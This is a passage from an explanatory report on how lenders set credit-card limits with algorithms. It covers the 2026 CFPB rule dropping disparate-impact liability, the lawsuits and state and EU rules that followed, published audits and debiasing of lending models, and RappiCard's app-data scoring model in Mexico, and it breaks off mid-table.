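A much older case comes closest to a learned policy for setting limits. CompuCredit marketed cards to people with poor credit. In 2008 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, accused it of using an undisclosed behavioral score to lower customers' limits. Customers scored worse if they used their cards at businesses such as bars, pawnshops, massage parlors, tire repair shops and marriage counselors. CompuCredit settled by agreeing to credit customers' accounts an estimated $114 million.

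The FTC accused CompuCredit of hiding the practice, not of discriminating. But people who pay a marriage counselor may be heading for a divorce, and divorce can lead to missed payments. An algorithm with access to purchase records could detect the same pattern without anyone looking for it. It would then be using something closely related to marital status, which lenders are not allowed to consider.

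### The change in federal law

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to stop lenders from discriminating by sex and marital status. Two years later it added race, religion, national origin, age and other traits. The CFPB now writes the detailed rules under the act, called Regulation B. From 1977, Regulation B recognized disparate impact, which it called the "effects test", so a lender could break the law without meaning to.

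On April 22, 2026, the CFPB published a rule that reverses this position, and it took effect on July 21. Regulation B now provides that the act does not include an effects test. Disparate treatment remains illegal. Using a neutral criterion as a stand-in for a protected trait also remains illegal, but only if someone designed or applied it intending to help or hurt people because of that trait.

Citi's treatment of Armenian Americans would therefore still be illegal, even if employees had programmed the software to refuse applicants from certain Glendale zip codes instead of checking surnames. But if an algorithm that maximizes profit gives people in those zip codes lower limits, and nobody at the issuer intended it, that is not discrimination under the new rule, even if another model would be as profitable with smaller gaps. Most of what examiners reported in January 2025 is not discrimination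 under the new rule either.

The change matters more for credit cards than for mortgages. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act, a separate law, allows disparate impact claims, and the CFPB cannot alter that. The housing law does not cover credit cards, as lawyers who favor the new rule point out in Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026).

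The rule also narrows a ban on discouraging people from applying. A lender may not state or imply that it will refuse people of a certain group, but its choice of where to advertise no longer counts as discouragement. The CFPB acknowledged that lenders may leave some groups out of their advertising. Blascak and Tranfaglia found that women received fewer card offers by mail than similar men, and a gap like that will be harder to challenge as discouragement. Companies can also no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for special credit programs, which the act allows for groups that have trouble getting credit.

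### Arguments over disparate impact

The legal dispute begins with the act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits. The CFPB reads this as a ban on treating people differently because of those traits. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* quotes the CFPB's conclusion that the act lacks "effects-based language". Opponents reply that the Supreme Court used the same phrase in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. On the wording alone, the CFPB seems to have the better argument, because the Court relied heavily on a clause about making homes "otherwise" unavailable when it accepted disparate impact in housing, and the credit law has no such clause.

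The law's history favors reading it to cover unintentional discrimination too. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which opened the first lawsuit against the rule, cites a 1976 Senate report that refers to *Griggs* as a model for the credit law. Regulators followed that reading for almost fifty years, and in 1995 and 1997 Congress rejected bills that would have limited the law to intentional discrimination. The CFPB answers that the text is clear enough that there is no need to consider the law's purpose and history.

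The CFPB also objects on constitutional grounds that the threat of liability pushes lenders to balance their results by race. The FTC takes this argument furthest in its August 2026 *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and "Unfair Discrimination" Claims*. It argues that almost every policy affects some groups more than others, that the business-need defense offers little protection in practice, and that balancing results is the only reliable way for a company to avoid liability.

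The record on credit cards does not support this worry. New York cleared Goldman Sachs of disparate impact without requiring equal average limits for women and men, and the CFPB's examiners asked issuers to consider only models that would still meet their business needs. But the worry has some basis, because a developer who chooses between two models by their effect on racial gaps is taking race into account. The National Fair Housing Alliance says that the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce raised a related concern that lenders may now stop looking for fairer models because they fear the CFPB would treat the search itself as disparate treatment.

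Another objection concerns the statistics. Card issuers generally may not ask applicants their race, so examiners estimate it from surnames and addresses. Suppose half of the people with an applicant's surname are Black and half are white, and a Black American is four times as likely as a white American to live in the applicant's neighborhood. The usual method then gives the applicant an 80% chance of being Black. The FTC criticizes the method for high error rates among minorities. These errors can make a gap look larger or smaller than it is, which is a good reason to distrust small gaps. They are a weaker reason to stop measuring gaps altogether, since better data could reduce the errors.

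People in the industry disagree about whether the old disparate impact standard held back innovation. Consumer Finance Monitor's lawyers argue that it created tension between compliance and innovation, and that lenders can now use advanced models with more confidence. A trade group whose members include the fintechs Block, Chime and Upstart told the CFPB that the disparate impact framework was good for innovation. The National Fair Housing Alliance says the CFPB gave no example of a lending policy that the old standard had prevented.

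The Alliance overstates its case when it argues that removing unjustified barriers helps all borrowers and disadvantages nobody. This can be true when a lender expands, but if the lender approves a fixed number of people, a new model replaces some of them with others. In the OCC's worked example, 300 borrowers gained approval and 300 lost it.

Two of the Alliance's fellow plaintiffs, BLDS and SolasAI, test lenders' models for discrimination. Both say they have lost work because their clients no longer need as much testing. This gives them a financial motive to oppose the rule, but their account is also early evidence that the rule is changing what lenders do.

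### The lawsuits and the states

The Alliance and its fellow plaintiffs sued in Washington, DC, on May 27, 2026. They argue that the rule conflicts with the act, that the CFPB analyzed the rule's costs poorly, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue it. They did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime, according to the National Consumer Law Center's guide for consumer lawyers, *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*. On October 29, the civil rights group National Urban League and an association of community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026).

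Cardholders can also sue issuers directly and argue that the act covers disparate impact regardless of what Regulation B provides. Since a 2024 Supreme Court decision, judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of a law. But a cardholder would need to know that a group was receiving lower limits, and only the issuer has the data to show it.

State law now matters more. On the day the CFPB published its rule, New York's regulator reminded lenders that decisions with a disparate impact may still break state law. New York's law covers the "rates, terms, or conditions of any form of credit", which should include a credit limit. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a vendor of compliance documents, New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025, and they explicitly cover lending decisions made with AI.

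Massachusetts has applied existing law to a lender's model. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle claims by the state attorney general. One of its models used the average loan default rate at the applicant's college, which the attorney general said put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. Earnest also automatically refused some applicants because of their immigration status and did not test its models for unequal results. A college's default rate describes other people who studied there, much as a zip code describes an applicant's neighbors, so a card issuer that used either would run a similar risk in Massachusetts.

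Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as lending. The legislature postponed that law and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower one, due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The new law mainly requires companies to tell people when automated systems contribute to important decisions, explain unfavorable results and give people a chance to correct wrong data.

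Many of the largest card issuers have national charters, which limits what states can inspect. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that a state can sue a national bank for breaking the state's fair lending law but cannot inspect the bank's records as a supervisor would. New York could examine nearly 400,000 Apple Card applications because Goldman Sachs's bank had a state charter. To get comparable records from an issuer such as JPMorgan Chase or Capital One, a state would first need enough evidence to sue.

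### What federal examiners look for now

Following President Trump's April 2025 order, bank supervisors began to abandon disparate impact before the CFPB changed its rule. The OCC removed it from its examinations that July, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, did so in August, according to a letter from members of the Senate Banking Committee. The senators objected that reviews of unequal outcomes had uncovered most of the discriminatory conduct that examiners found. The OCC also postponed upcoming fair lending examinations, according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

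In spring 2026 the CFPB told Congress that its examiners no longer use disparate impact and look for direct evidence of intent, as Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026) reports. Employees create such evidence when they discuss what they are doing, as some at Citi did despite the warnings, but an algorithm that maximizes profit produces no such record. Examiners who look only for intent will therefore mainly find deliberate discrimination by employees, which automation already makes less common, and will miss the unintended disparities that algorithms could make more common.

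Federal supervisors still check models for other reasons. A bank needs to know whether its model predicts default accurately, and a model that misjudges a large group of customers may fail that test too. But they have withdrawn some of their more specific advice. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) replaced several documents on managing model risk and cancelled the agency's 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models, which had an appendix on compliance. In August 2026, seven federal agencies withdrew a statement that had encouraged special purpose credit programs, according to NCUA's *HUD Leads Interagency Rescission of 2022 Statement on Special Purpose Credit Programs* (2026).

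In November 2026 the OCC issued a framework for supervising banks' use of AI. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, objected that the framework leaves banks to decide how AI affects fair lending. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026) reports that the group also criticized the framework for not addressing models that reject creditworthy people without a clear reason. Better Markets wants lenders to explain every unfavorable decision made with AI and to submit their models to independent audits.

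### When a US issuer must explain a limit

The 2026 rule did not change issuers' duty to give reasons. That duty applies only when an issuer takes "adverse action", and Regulation B's definition of that term excludes many low limits.

| What the issuer does | Must it give reasons? |
|---|---|
| Refuses an application | Yes |
| Approves a card with a low limit when the applicant named no amount | No |
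| Offers a lower limit than the applicant requested | Only if the applicant does not accept or use the card |
| Refuses an increase that the customer requested | Yes |
| Never offers an unrequested increase | No |
| Cuts the limit | Usually, unless the account is inactive or behind on payments, or the cut covers nearly all similar accounts |

An issuer that lowers a customer's limit generally has 30 days to send its reasons or tell the customer how to request them. The customer may therefore not learn why until after a payment has failed.

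Under these rules, the entrepreneur's wife would still have no federal right to an explanation of her first limit, but the bank would have had to explain its decision if she had applied for an increase and been refused. That requirement gives people with surprisingly low limits a practical reason to ask for more, although issuers refuse most requests.

The reasons must be specific and describe the factors the lender actually used. The CFPB said in its 2025 report that a lender cannot excuse itself by claiming its model is too complex to understand. Many lenders use separate software to estimate which inputs lowered an applicant's score most, but they must verify that these estimates are accurate. Examiners found that car lenders with complex models had not done so. In its 2023 guidance, the CFPB used a limit cut as an example. An issuer that lowers a limit because of how someone spends probably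 has to name the behavior, since "purchasing history" is too vague. Under that guidance, a CompuCredit customer would have learned that paying a marriage counselor had led to the lower limit.

Learned policies could make it awkward for issuers to give honest reasons for refusing a credit increase. In the worked example based on Rappi's formula, two customers have the same risk, but only the one paying 4% interest a month gets an increase. If the customer paying 2% asked for more credit and the issuer applied that formula, the accurate reason for refusal would be that the customer does not pay enough interest. It would be false to cite the customer's credit history instead.

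### Rules in the European Union

European law still recognizes indirect discrimination, its equivalent of disparate impact. EU directives ban indirect discrimination based on race or sex in the supply of goods and services, including credit, unless the lender can show that the practice is an appropriate and necessary way to reach a legitimate aim.

The EU also gives borrowers broader rights to an explanation. Its new Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from November 20, 2026, covers credit cards as well as loans. If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether someone can repay, that person can ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and have a member of staff review both the assessment and the decision. These rights apply even if the lender approves the credit, so a new cardholder with a low limit could probably use them too. Lenders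 may not base the assessment on data from social networks or on sensitive data such as health records. In addition to following the new restrictions on unrequested increases, they must check again that the customer can repay before raising the amount of credit significantly.

The EU's data protection law already limited decisions made entirely by software. In 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender relies heavily on it. In a later case, a phone company had refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court ruled in 2025 that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how her data had affected the result, and that a mathematical formula alone would not be enough.

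The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine the training data for bias, and lenders will have to assess a system's effects on people's rights before using it. These duties were to start on August 2, 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to December 2, 2027. The high-risk label applies more clearly to a model that predicts default than to one that sets limits to maximize profit. If an issuer keeps the two models separate, as Rappi's simulator did by taking each customer's probability of default as given, it may argue that only the default model is high-risk.

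## Audits of lenders' models and attempts to correct them

In January 2025 the CFPB's examiners reported that card issuers could have used fairer models, but they published no figures. A few outsiders with access to lenders' data have published figures. Most of their work covers personal loans for fixed amounts, so some of their methods need changes to work for credit limits.

### What each group's loans earn

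In *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) audited a large US fintech platform that approves and prices personal loans without human involvement. They had repayment records for 79,251 three-year loans from 2019, along with every variable the platform used to estimate risk. The platform had inferred borrowers' race from surnames and addresses, and their sex from first names.

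The test compares what the lender earned on loans to each group. Suppose a lender makes 100 one-year loans of $1,000 to women and 100 to men, charges everyone 20%, and expects 8 borrowers in each group to default and repay nothing. It expects to collect $110,400 from each group, a return of 10.4%. If 7 women and 9 men default instead, the loans to women return 11.6% and the loans to men return 9.2%. The lender charged women too much for their risk and men too little. To earn 10.4% on both groups, it would have had to charge women about 18.7% and men about 21.3%.

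Default rates are easier to compare but can mislead. A lender that correctly refuses everyone with a default risk above 10% treats all applicants alike, but default rates will differ between two groups if most borrowers in one have a 2% risk and most in the other have a 9% risk. An earlier version of the study, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination*, explains that comparing returns largely avoids this problem, because accurate interest rates already make up for differences in risk.

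Loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers returned between 8.3% and 8.8% a year, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%. Loans to women returned 9.1% and loans to men 8.3%. Black borrowers and men therefore got easier terms relative to their risk. Black borrowers' interest rates made up for less of the lender's losses, but they weren't necessarily lower than white borrowers' rates.

Coots and colleagues found that low risk did not explain the low returns on loans to Black borrowers and men. The platform aims for a higher return on riskier loans. These borrowers were among the riskiest groups, and the platform's return targets for them were among the highest. The researchers also tested whether these borrowers were better at turning down expensive offers. They used 125,345 later applications to estimate what the platform would have earned if every approved applicant had taken the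 loan they first requested. The same gaps appeared, though the estimate assumes that people who declined a loan would have repaid much like those who accepted one.

The most likely cause is an error in the risk estimates. The platform withheld its own risk score, so the researchers built a substitute from the same variables. The substitute underestimated the risk of Black borrowers and slightly overestimated that of women. The platform's actual prices suggest the same errors, because among people charged the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men. Bakker and colleagues found a similar error for Black borrowers in ordinary credit scores, so the platform was probably not unusual in this respect.

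### Equal returns with unequal access

An audit that compares lenders' returns across groups would not detect discrimination in who gets a loan. If a lender refused half of all qualified Black applicants at random but priced the remaining loans perfectly, its returns would still be equal across groups. Coots and colleagues acknowledge this and limit their conclusions to pricing.

The same thing can happen without any such policy when one group has little credit history on file. A lender that can't tell that group's safe applicants from its risky ones may refuse them all, or charge them all the same rate so that the safe borrowers pay for the risky ones. The lender would pass the test in either case. The mortgage lenders that Blattner and Nelson studied came close to this, applying similar standards to each group but approving them at unequal rates.

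Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2024) argue in *Modernizing Fair Lending* that regulators have focused too narrowly on approval and interest rates. They propose also comparing how accurately a model identifies creditworthy people in each group. Such an audit could detect the thin-file problem if it had some evidence of whether refused applicants would have repaid.

### Putting sex or race into the model

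Coots and colleagues also trained a model that used borrowers' estimated race and sex. Its predictions matched actual default rates in every group. The researchers then estimated how using this model would change the platform's decisions.

| | Approval rate | Average interest rate |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | −3 points | +0.8 points |
| Other racial groups | +1 point | Little change |
| Women | +1.5 points | Little change |
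| Men | −0.5 points | +0.3 points |

The new model ranked individual borrowers hardly any better, with its AUC (a ranking measure on which random guessing scores 0.5) rising from 0.665 to 0.667. Including race and sex mainly raised or lowered the estimates for whole groups. A lender therefore gains little accuracy from using them, even though doing so considerably changes some borrowers' terms.

US lenders are not allowed to use traits such as sex. The argument for changing that rule rests mostly on the treatment of women. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* gives an example in which a woman with three years of work experience is as good a risk as a man with five. A lender would like to approve both and refuse men with only three years. If its model has no data on sex, it has to treat everyone with three years alike, and because most past borrowers were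 men, it treats them all like men. The lender therefore refuses the woman and loses a good customer.

Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, trained models on public data from the consumer lender Home Credit under three legal regimes. *Anti-discrimination Laws, AI and Gender Bias in Fintech Lending* (Ovchinnikov, 2022) describes the regimes: one let lenders collect and use applicants' gender, one let them collect it but not use it in individual decisions, and one banned both. Removing gender increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%.

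The study measures discrimination as the gap between the repayment rates of approved women and approved men, and a gap that has grown 2.8 times can still be small. A gap of half a percentage point, for example, would grow to only 1.4 points. The measure also has the weakness of any comparison of default rates, though it is more informative here than in most audits because the study compares models on the same data.

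Researchers working with a commercial bank in the Dominican Republic used data on 20,000 low-income people, half of them women, to train one model on everyone and another on women alone. Under the women-only model, 93% of the women got more credit. MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* reported these early results in 2019. According to Sean Higgins, one of the researchers, women there repay more reliably than men, and a shared model averages the two groups. This explains why almost all the women gained. The result does not show that the women-only model was any better at telling reliable women from unreliable ones.

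Higgins wants the law to allow lenders to use race and sex. The legal scholar Andrew Selbst warned in the same article that this would let bad actors discriminate in ways regulators would struggle to police. He also worried about harm to transgender and nonbinary people, whom a model with only two categories for sex may misjudge.

Using sex to set rates also raises a moral objection. A woman gets a better rate because other women repay, which is not her doing, and a man with an identical record pays more because of how other men repay. The audit by Coots and colleagues strengthens this objection, because under the same principle a Black applicant who has never missed a payment would pay extra because other Black borrowers default more often. Lenders could use sex but not race, or use a trait only when it helps a disadvantaged group. Either might be good policy, but the justification would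 no longer be simply that accurate prices are fair.

Supporters answer that lenders using any credit model judge people by others who resemble them. This is true, but a person can pay down a debt or build a longer credit record, and can't reasonably be expected to change race or sex. The case for collecting data on race and sex is much stronger than the case for using it in decisions. Kelley and colleagues argue that lenders should at least be able to measure discrimination, which is hard to do when they have to guess these traits from names.

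### Corrections and their costs

A lender can try to reduce a gap by changing the training data, the training process or the final decisions.

Reweighting makes some past borrowers count for more than others in the data used to train a model. Suppose 850 of 1,000 past borrowers repaid, including 150 of the 200 in group B. If repayment were unrelated to group, 170 of those 200 would have repaid. The standard version of the method therefore counts each group B borrower who repaid as 170 ÷ 150, or about 1.13 people, and each who defaulted as 30 ÷ 50, or 0.6. The model is then trained on data in which both groups repay equally often. If group B's members are more likely to default, however, the model may underestimate their risk, the error Coots and colleagues found for Black borrowers.

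Kelley and colleagues tried a simpler change, adding women to the training data or removing men until the numbers were balanced. In the INSEAD example, a typical person with three years of experience then looks more like a woman, so the lender approves everyone with that much experience. More women get loans, but so do men who are too risky, and profit falls.

In adversarial debiasing, a second model detects group differences in the first model's output, and the training process penalizes the first model for them. Developers need data on group membership for training but not for each new applicant. The method is flexible, but it can be hard to explain why a particular person's score changed.

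Lenders can also leave the model unchanged and adjust the cutoff, for example by approving borderline applicants from a disadvantaged group and refusing borderline applicants from the other group. This is the most direct correction and the easiest to understand. But in the US it would usually be disparate treatment.

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) compared several of these methods on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. About 15% of the borrowers defaulted within a year. The approval ratio in the table is the approval rate for a marginalized ethnic and socioeconomic group divided by the rate for other applicants, so 1 means equal rates.

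| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve 35% of the marginalized group at a ratio of 0.58 and 50% at a ratio of 0.84. Reweighting did slightly better, with a ratio of 0.85, and lowered AUC by 0.011. Alcarva concludes that fairness and accuracy conflict less than people assume.

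AUC is a poor measure of what reweighting costs a lender. It measures how well a model ranks people across the whole range of risk, while a lender's profit depends heavily on the people near its cutoff. In a simulation by Valdrighi and colleagues where defaults were very costly, nearly closing the gap reduced profit by 61%. An issuer considering reweighting would need to estimate the cost in money, based on its own losses.

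The neural network was more accurate than the regression, but its results were less equal, as with Fuster and colleagues' mortgage model. Kelley and colleagues, however, report that machine learning discriminated less than traditional statistics. Both results can be right because the studies measure different things. A more accurate model can narrow the gap between the repayment rates of approved women and men while widening the gap in how many women and men are approved.

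Kelley and colleagues also found two ways to reduce discrimination against women with little or no loss of profit. The first, which slightly lowered profit, is to use data on gender when choosing a model's settings, such as the number of variables, but not when fitting the model. The second is to predict each applicant's gender from other data and use the prediction in the decision. The predictions were up to 91% accurate, and using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. In the US, though, a lender that did this would be deliberately using a stand-in for sex.

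### Searching among equally good models

Many models can predict default about equally well. One might rely more on the length of someone's credit history and another on recent payments, and the two will refuse different people. A lender that builds only one model can't tell whether another would predict default just as well with a smaller gap between groups.

Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, turned this search into an optimization problem. Their program looks for the model with the smallest gap between groups, provided it refuses no more good payers and approves no more defaulters than the lender's existing model. Given enough time, it either finds the best such model or proves that none exists. The proof covers only models that add up weighted variables, so a more complex alternative might still exist.

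One of their tests compared how often a standard model refused good payers with thin files and good payers with thick files. It used data on 10,459 applicants from a public dataset released by FICO, a credit scoring company.

| | Existing model | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in refusals of good payers | 13.9 points | 3.3 points |
| Good payers refused, overall | 52.3% | 50.9% |
| Defaulters approved, overall | 9.6% | 8.6% |

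The alternative was better on every measure. However, it had an advantage because the program chose it using the same applicants used to calculate these figures, while the existing model came from other data. The researchers therefore checked their alternatives on a third set of applicants. The improvement held up in 15 of 18 tests, some of which used a German loan dataset or an income dataset.

Small datasets are a particular problem for this method. On the German data, the program had only about 200 applicants and 56 variables. It found alternative models that refused no good payers, while one of the existing models refused 36% of them. A model that seems this good is probably fitted too closely to its sample. A large card issuer with millions of accounts would have less of this problem overall, but could still have it for small groups.

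*The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that lenders should have to make a reasonable search for less discriminatory models, because a lender can hardly call its model necessary if moderate effort would have found an equally accurate one with smaller gaps between groups. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), based on 35 interviews with people who work in or around fair lending, found that financial institutions have a minimum of safeguards that other industries mostly lack, but that their tests and searches vary widely.

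### How much accuracy to give up

The most detailed public account of such a search concerns Upstart, a fintech whose models approve and price loans for banks and investors. In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, accused it of charging graduates of historically Black colleges more than similar borrowers. Upstart disputed this, but then agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its model as an independent monitor.

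Before testing began, Upstart switched from grouping colleges by their students' average admission test scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the income figures for colleges where at least 80% of students belong to one racial minority. If graduates of such a college earn 10% more than the average for those colleges, the model treats it like any other college whose graduates earn 10% above average. The adjustment removes the average difference between the two kinds of college, but the model still assesses applicants partly by their classmates.

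Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports, found no evidence that any single variable was a close stand-in for race, sex or age, but its method could not rule out that combinations of variables were. Black applicants' approval rate was less than 90% of white applicants', the threshold below which the monitor would look for an alternative model. The monitor tried many combinations of variables and settings and found a model that would probably have reduced the gap, but by then Upstart had already replaced the model under review.

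The two sides could not agree on how much less accurate a fairer model could be. Because a model's error varies with the data used to test it, the monitor, Relman Colfax, estimated in its third report (2022) that the average error of Upstart's model was uncertain by about 10 points on the company's own scale. It proposed accepting any fairer model whose average error fell within that range.

If the existing model had an average error of 500 points and the alternative 508, the monitor would accept the alternative. Upstart tests both models on the same slices of data and compares their errors on each slice. If the alternative is 7 to 9 points worse on every slice, Upstart concludes that it really is worse and rejects it. The company said its business depends on accurate predictions, because banks and investors provide the money.

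Upstart's comparison tests both models on the same borrowers, so it is the better way to find out whether one predicts worse than the other. But a difference can be consistent and still too small to matter. In one experiment, the monitor's alternative was 8.9 points worse than the original on loans from the training period, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from the following quarter. It did better than the original on two of five subsets of those later loans. The experiment was an imperfect test because the monitor had chosen which variables to drop using data that included later loans.

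The monitor's range shrinks from about 10 points to about 5 when the test uses 15 slices instead of 5. This is a weakness, because the accuracy a lender gives up for fairness should not depend on how many times it repeats a test. It would make more sense to set the limit in money and in people refused. The monitor made a rough estimate of this kind, and expected its alternative to benefit Upstart directly but to affect the banks and investors that fund the loans. For predicting default alone, the alternative was almost indistinguishable from the original. The differences were larger when the model also had to predict early repayment, which deprives investors of interest.

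Other lenders are more flexible, according to the monitor. Some accept a fairer model if a standard accuracy measure falls by less than 5%, the same drop they would tolerate before rebuilding a model for ordinary business reasons. This seems sensible, since it holds lenders to a standard they already use. A lender that insists on exactly equal accuracy will rarely adopt a fairer model, because its developers chose the existing one for its top score on that measure. The monitor warned that elaborate testing could then become "window-dressing".

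Upstart adopted most of the monitor's other recommendations and developed its own form of adversarial debiasing. It planned to use this method when a group's approval rate fell below 80% of the comparison group's, or when the model overestimated a group's risk. If the approval rate was between 80% and 90% of the comparison group's, Upstart would normally use a more traditional search. Upstart said its approach could reduce gaps substantially, but the monitor did not check this claim.

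### From approvals to limits

The simplest of these measures to apply to limits is one the monitor recommends for outcomes that are amounts, such as interest rates and credit lines:

standardized difference = (average for one group − average for the other) ÷ standard deviation for everyone

For interest rates, the monitor looked for an alternative model if the result was above 0.30. If card limits had a standard deviation of $8,000, the result would be 0.11 for the gap of $868 per card that Blascak and Tranfaglia found between women and men, and 0.43 for GAO's raw gap of $3,412 for majority-Black zip codes. Under the same threshold, only the GAO gap would lead to a search for an alternative model.

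The profit test is harder to apply to credit cards. A lender making personal loans is supposed to adjust the interest rate until every loan earns what it should. Card issuers vary rates much less and adjust the limit instead, so average profit can differ between groups even when every limit is right. The following figures show the yearly profit from each extra $1,000 of limit for two customers.

| Part of the limit | Customer A | Customer B |
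|---|---|---|
| First $1,000 | $90 | $40 |
| Second $1,000 | $50 | $20 |
| Third $1,000 | $10 | $10 |
| Fourth $1,000 | −$5 | −$5 |

The most profitable limit for both A and B is $3,000, but A earns the issuer $150 and B earns it $70. An auditor who compared these totals would wrongly conclude that the issuer had been too strict with A. The relevant comparison is the profit on the last $1,000 of each limit. An issuer could measure this by raising limits slightly for a random sample of each group.

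To cover credit limits, an audit like the one by Coots and colleagues would have to test the lender's forecasts of borrowing as well as its default model. In the worked example based on Rappi's formula, a limit increase earned the lender 1.21 if the customer was expected to owe 60 more. If the model predicted that women would owe only 45 more when they would actually owe 60, the lender would expect to lose 0.50 and refuse the increase, even if its estimates of their default risk were perfect. Neither reweighting nor adversarial debiasing can supply the missing evidence about how women would use limits they never received.

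A search for alternatives can, in principle, cover limits too. The issuer would look for the policy with the smallest gap in limits among those that earn nearly as much as its current one. As with any learned policy, the issuer would have to estimate the profit from giving some customers limits they have never had.

Which gap an issuer tries to reduce also matters, because customers borrow more when their limits rise. If an issuer raised women's limits by $868 per card and they borrowed 30% of the increase, as Bord and colleagues' results suggest, they would owe about $260 more per card. At 27.5% interest, that would cost them about $72 a year. A search that minimized only the gap in limits would leave out this cost. An issuer could instead compare limits separately for customers who carry a balance and those who pay in full, and track each group's interest costs and missed payments after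 the change.

Outsiders could do some of this auditing if they had the data. Relman Colfax, Upstart and the two advocacy groups jointly recommended public reporting for every kind of credit, modeled on the loan-by-loan records that mortgage lenders publish. The data would include race and sex as reported by borrowers. An audit of credit card limits would need records of the first decision and of later increases, cuts and balances.

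## Competition between banks and fintechs

An audit of one lender's model can show whom that lender refuses, but not whether those people get credit elsewhere. If a fintech accepts reliable borrowers whom banks turn away, the banks' mistakes do less harm. But a fintech can also grow by attracting customers whom banks already serve. Suppose a bank refuses 40 of 100 applicants, and 25 of the 40 would have repaid. A fintech that lends to 15 of those 25 widens access to credit. If it instead attracts the bank's 15 safest customers with a lower rate, it gains the same number of customers without extending credit to anyone new.

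### Lending on delivery orders

Mexico is a good place to look for wider access to credit because few people there have bank credit, and a credit card is usually a borrower's first formal loan. At the end of 2021, five institutions held 87% of the cards issued by traditional lenders. By early 2023, Nu, the Mexican arm of the Brazilian digital bank Nubank, had become the country's fifth-largest card issuer. These figures come from *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024), which studies another newcomer, RappiCard Mexico, a joint venture between Rappi and the bank Banorte.

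Most fintech lenders still rely partly on credit bureau scores, so they mainly help people who already have a credit record. Chioda and colleagues studied only applicants with no score from the Mexican bureau. None had held a credit card before, and their average age was 25. RappiCard had been using a few simple rules to choose among such applicants. In a random sample of 686,277 who applied between November 2020 and November 2022, 136,062 got a card.

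The researchers used the repayment records of 123,042 of these cardholders to train and test a model that predicts who will fall more than 60 days behind. Its inputs include every item a person had ordered through the app, its price, the tip, whether they paid in cash, their type of phone, their email provider, and facts about their neighborhood.

The model's AUC was 0.752. A study in India that Chioda and colleagues cite reached only 0.674 for people without a credit history. In slides from March 2025, Chioda and colleagues report 0.796 for a larger sample of about 155,000 cards. These figures are only roughly comparable, because AUC also depends on how many people in a sample default and how varied the sample is.

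Information on phones, email and the like was more useful than delivery orders. Leaving it out lowered the AUC by 0.044, compared with 0.028 for leaving out the orders. In the 2025 version, the drop from leaving out the phone and email information grew to 0.124. An expensive phone is probably a sign of income, so the model may sort applicants partly by wealth. The model also has a thin-file problem, since it predicts less well for people with few orders. The AUC was 0.707 for people who had placed at most two orders, compared with 0.777 for those with 27 or more.

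This result is still more favorable to alternative data than those from Rappi's limit simulator and the Apple Card trial. App data seems most useful when a lender has no other data, whereas the people in the simulator already had a record on the card.

It is less clear whether the model would give more people a card. At a cutoff of 20% predicted risk, which matches RappiCard's target, it would have refused about 45% of the people who already had one. To issue as many cards as the old rules did, it would have to approve about 11% of the 550,000 applicants in the sample who did not get one. That seems achievable, but nobody knows how those applicants would have repaid. RappiCard planned to adopt the model and later give cards to a random sample of people the model rejects, which would help show how such applicants repay.

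### Separate models for women and men

In Mexico, about 12% of men and 8% of women have a credit card from a financial institution. Lenders there may use gender in their models. Since 2021, banking rules have reduced the default risk that banks must assume for women's personal loans by 4%. A risk of 10% becomes 9.6%, so the bank sets aside less money.

Chioda and colleagues, including Sean Higgins, who also worked on the Dominican study of a women-only model, trained one model on women and another on men, then compared the pair with a single model trained on everyone. They reasoned that a habit such as paying in cash may be more predictive for one sex than the other, and that a shared model may not fully learn the difference. The single model also had gender as an input, so the comparison does not test using gender against ignoring it.

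| | One model | Separate models |
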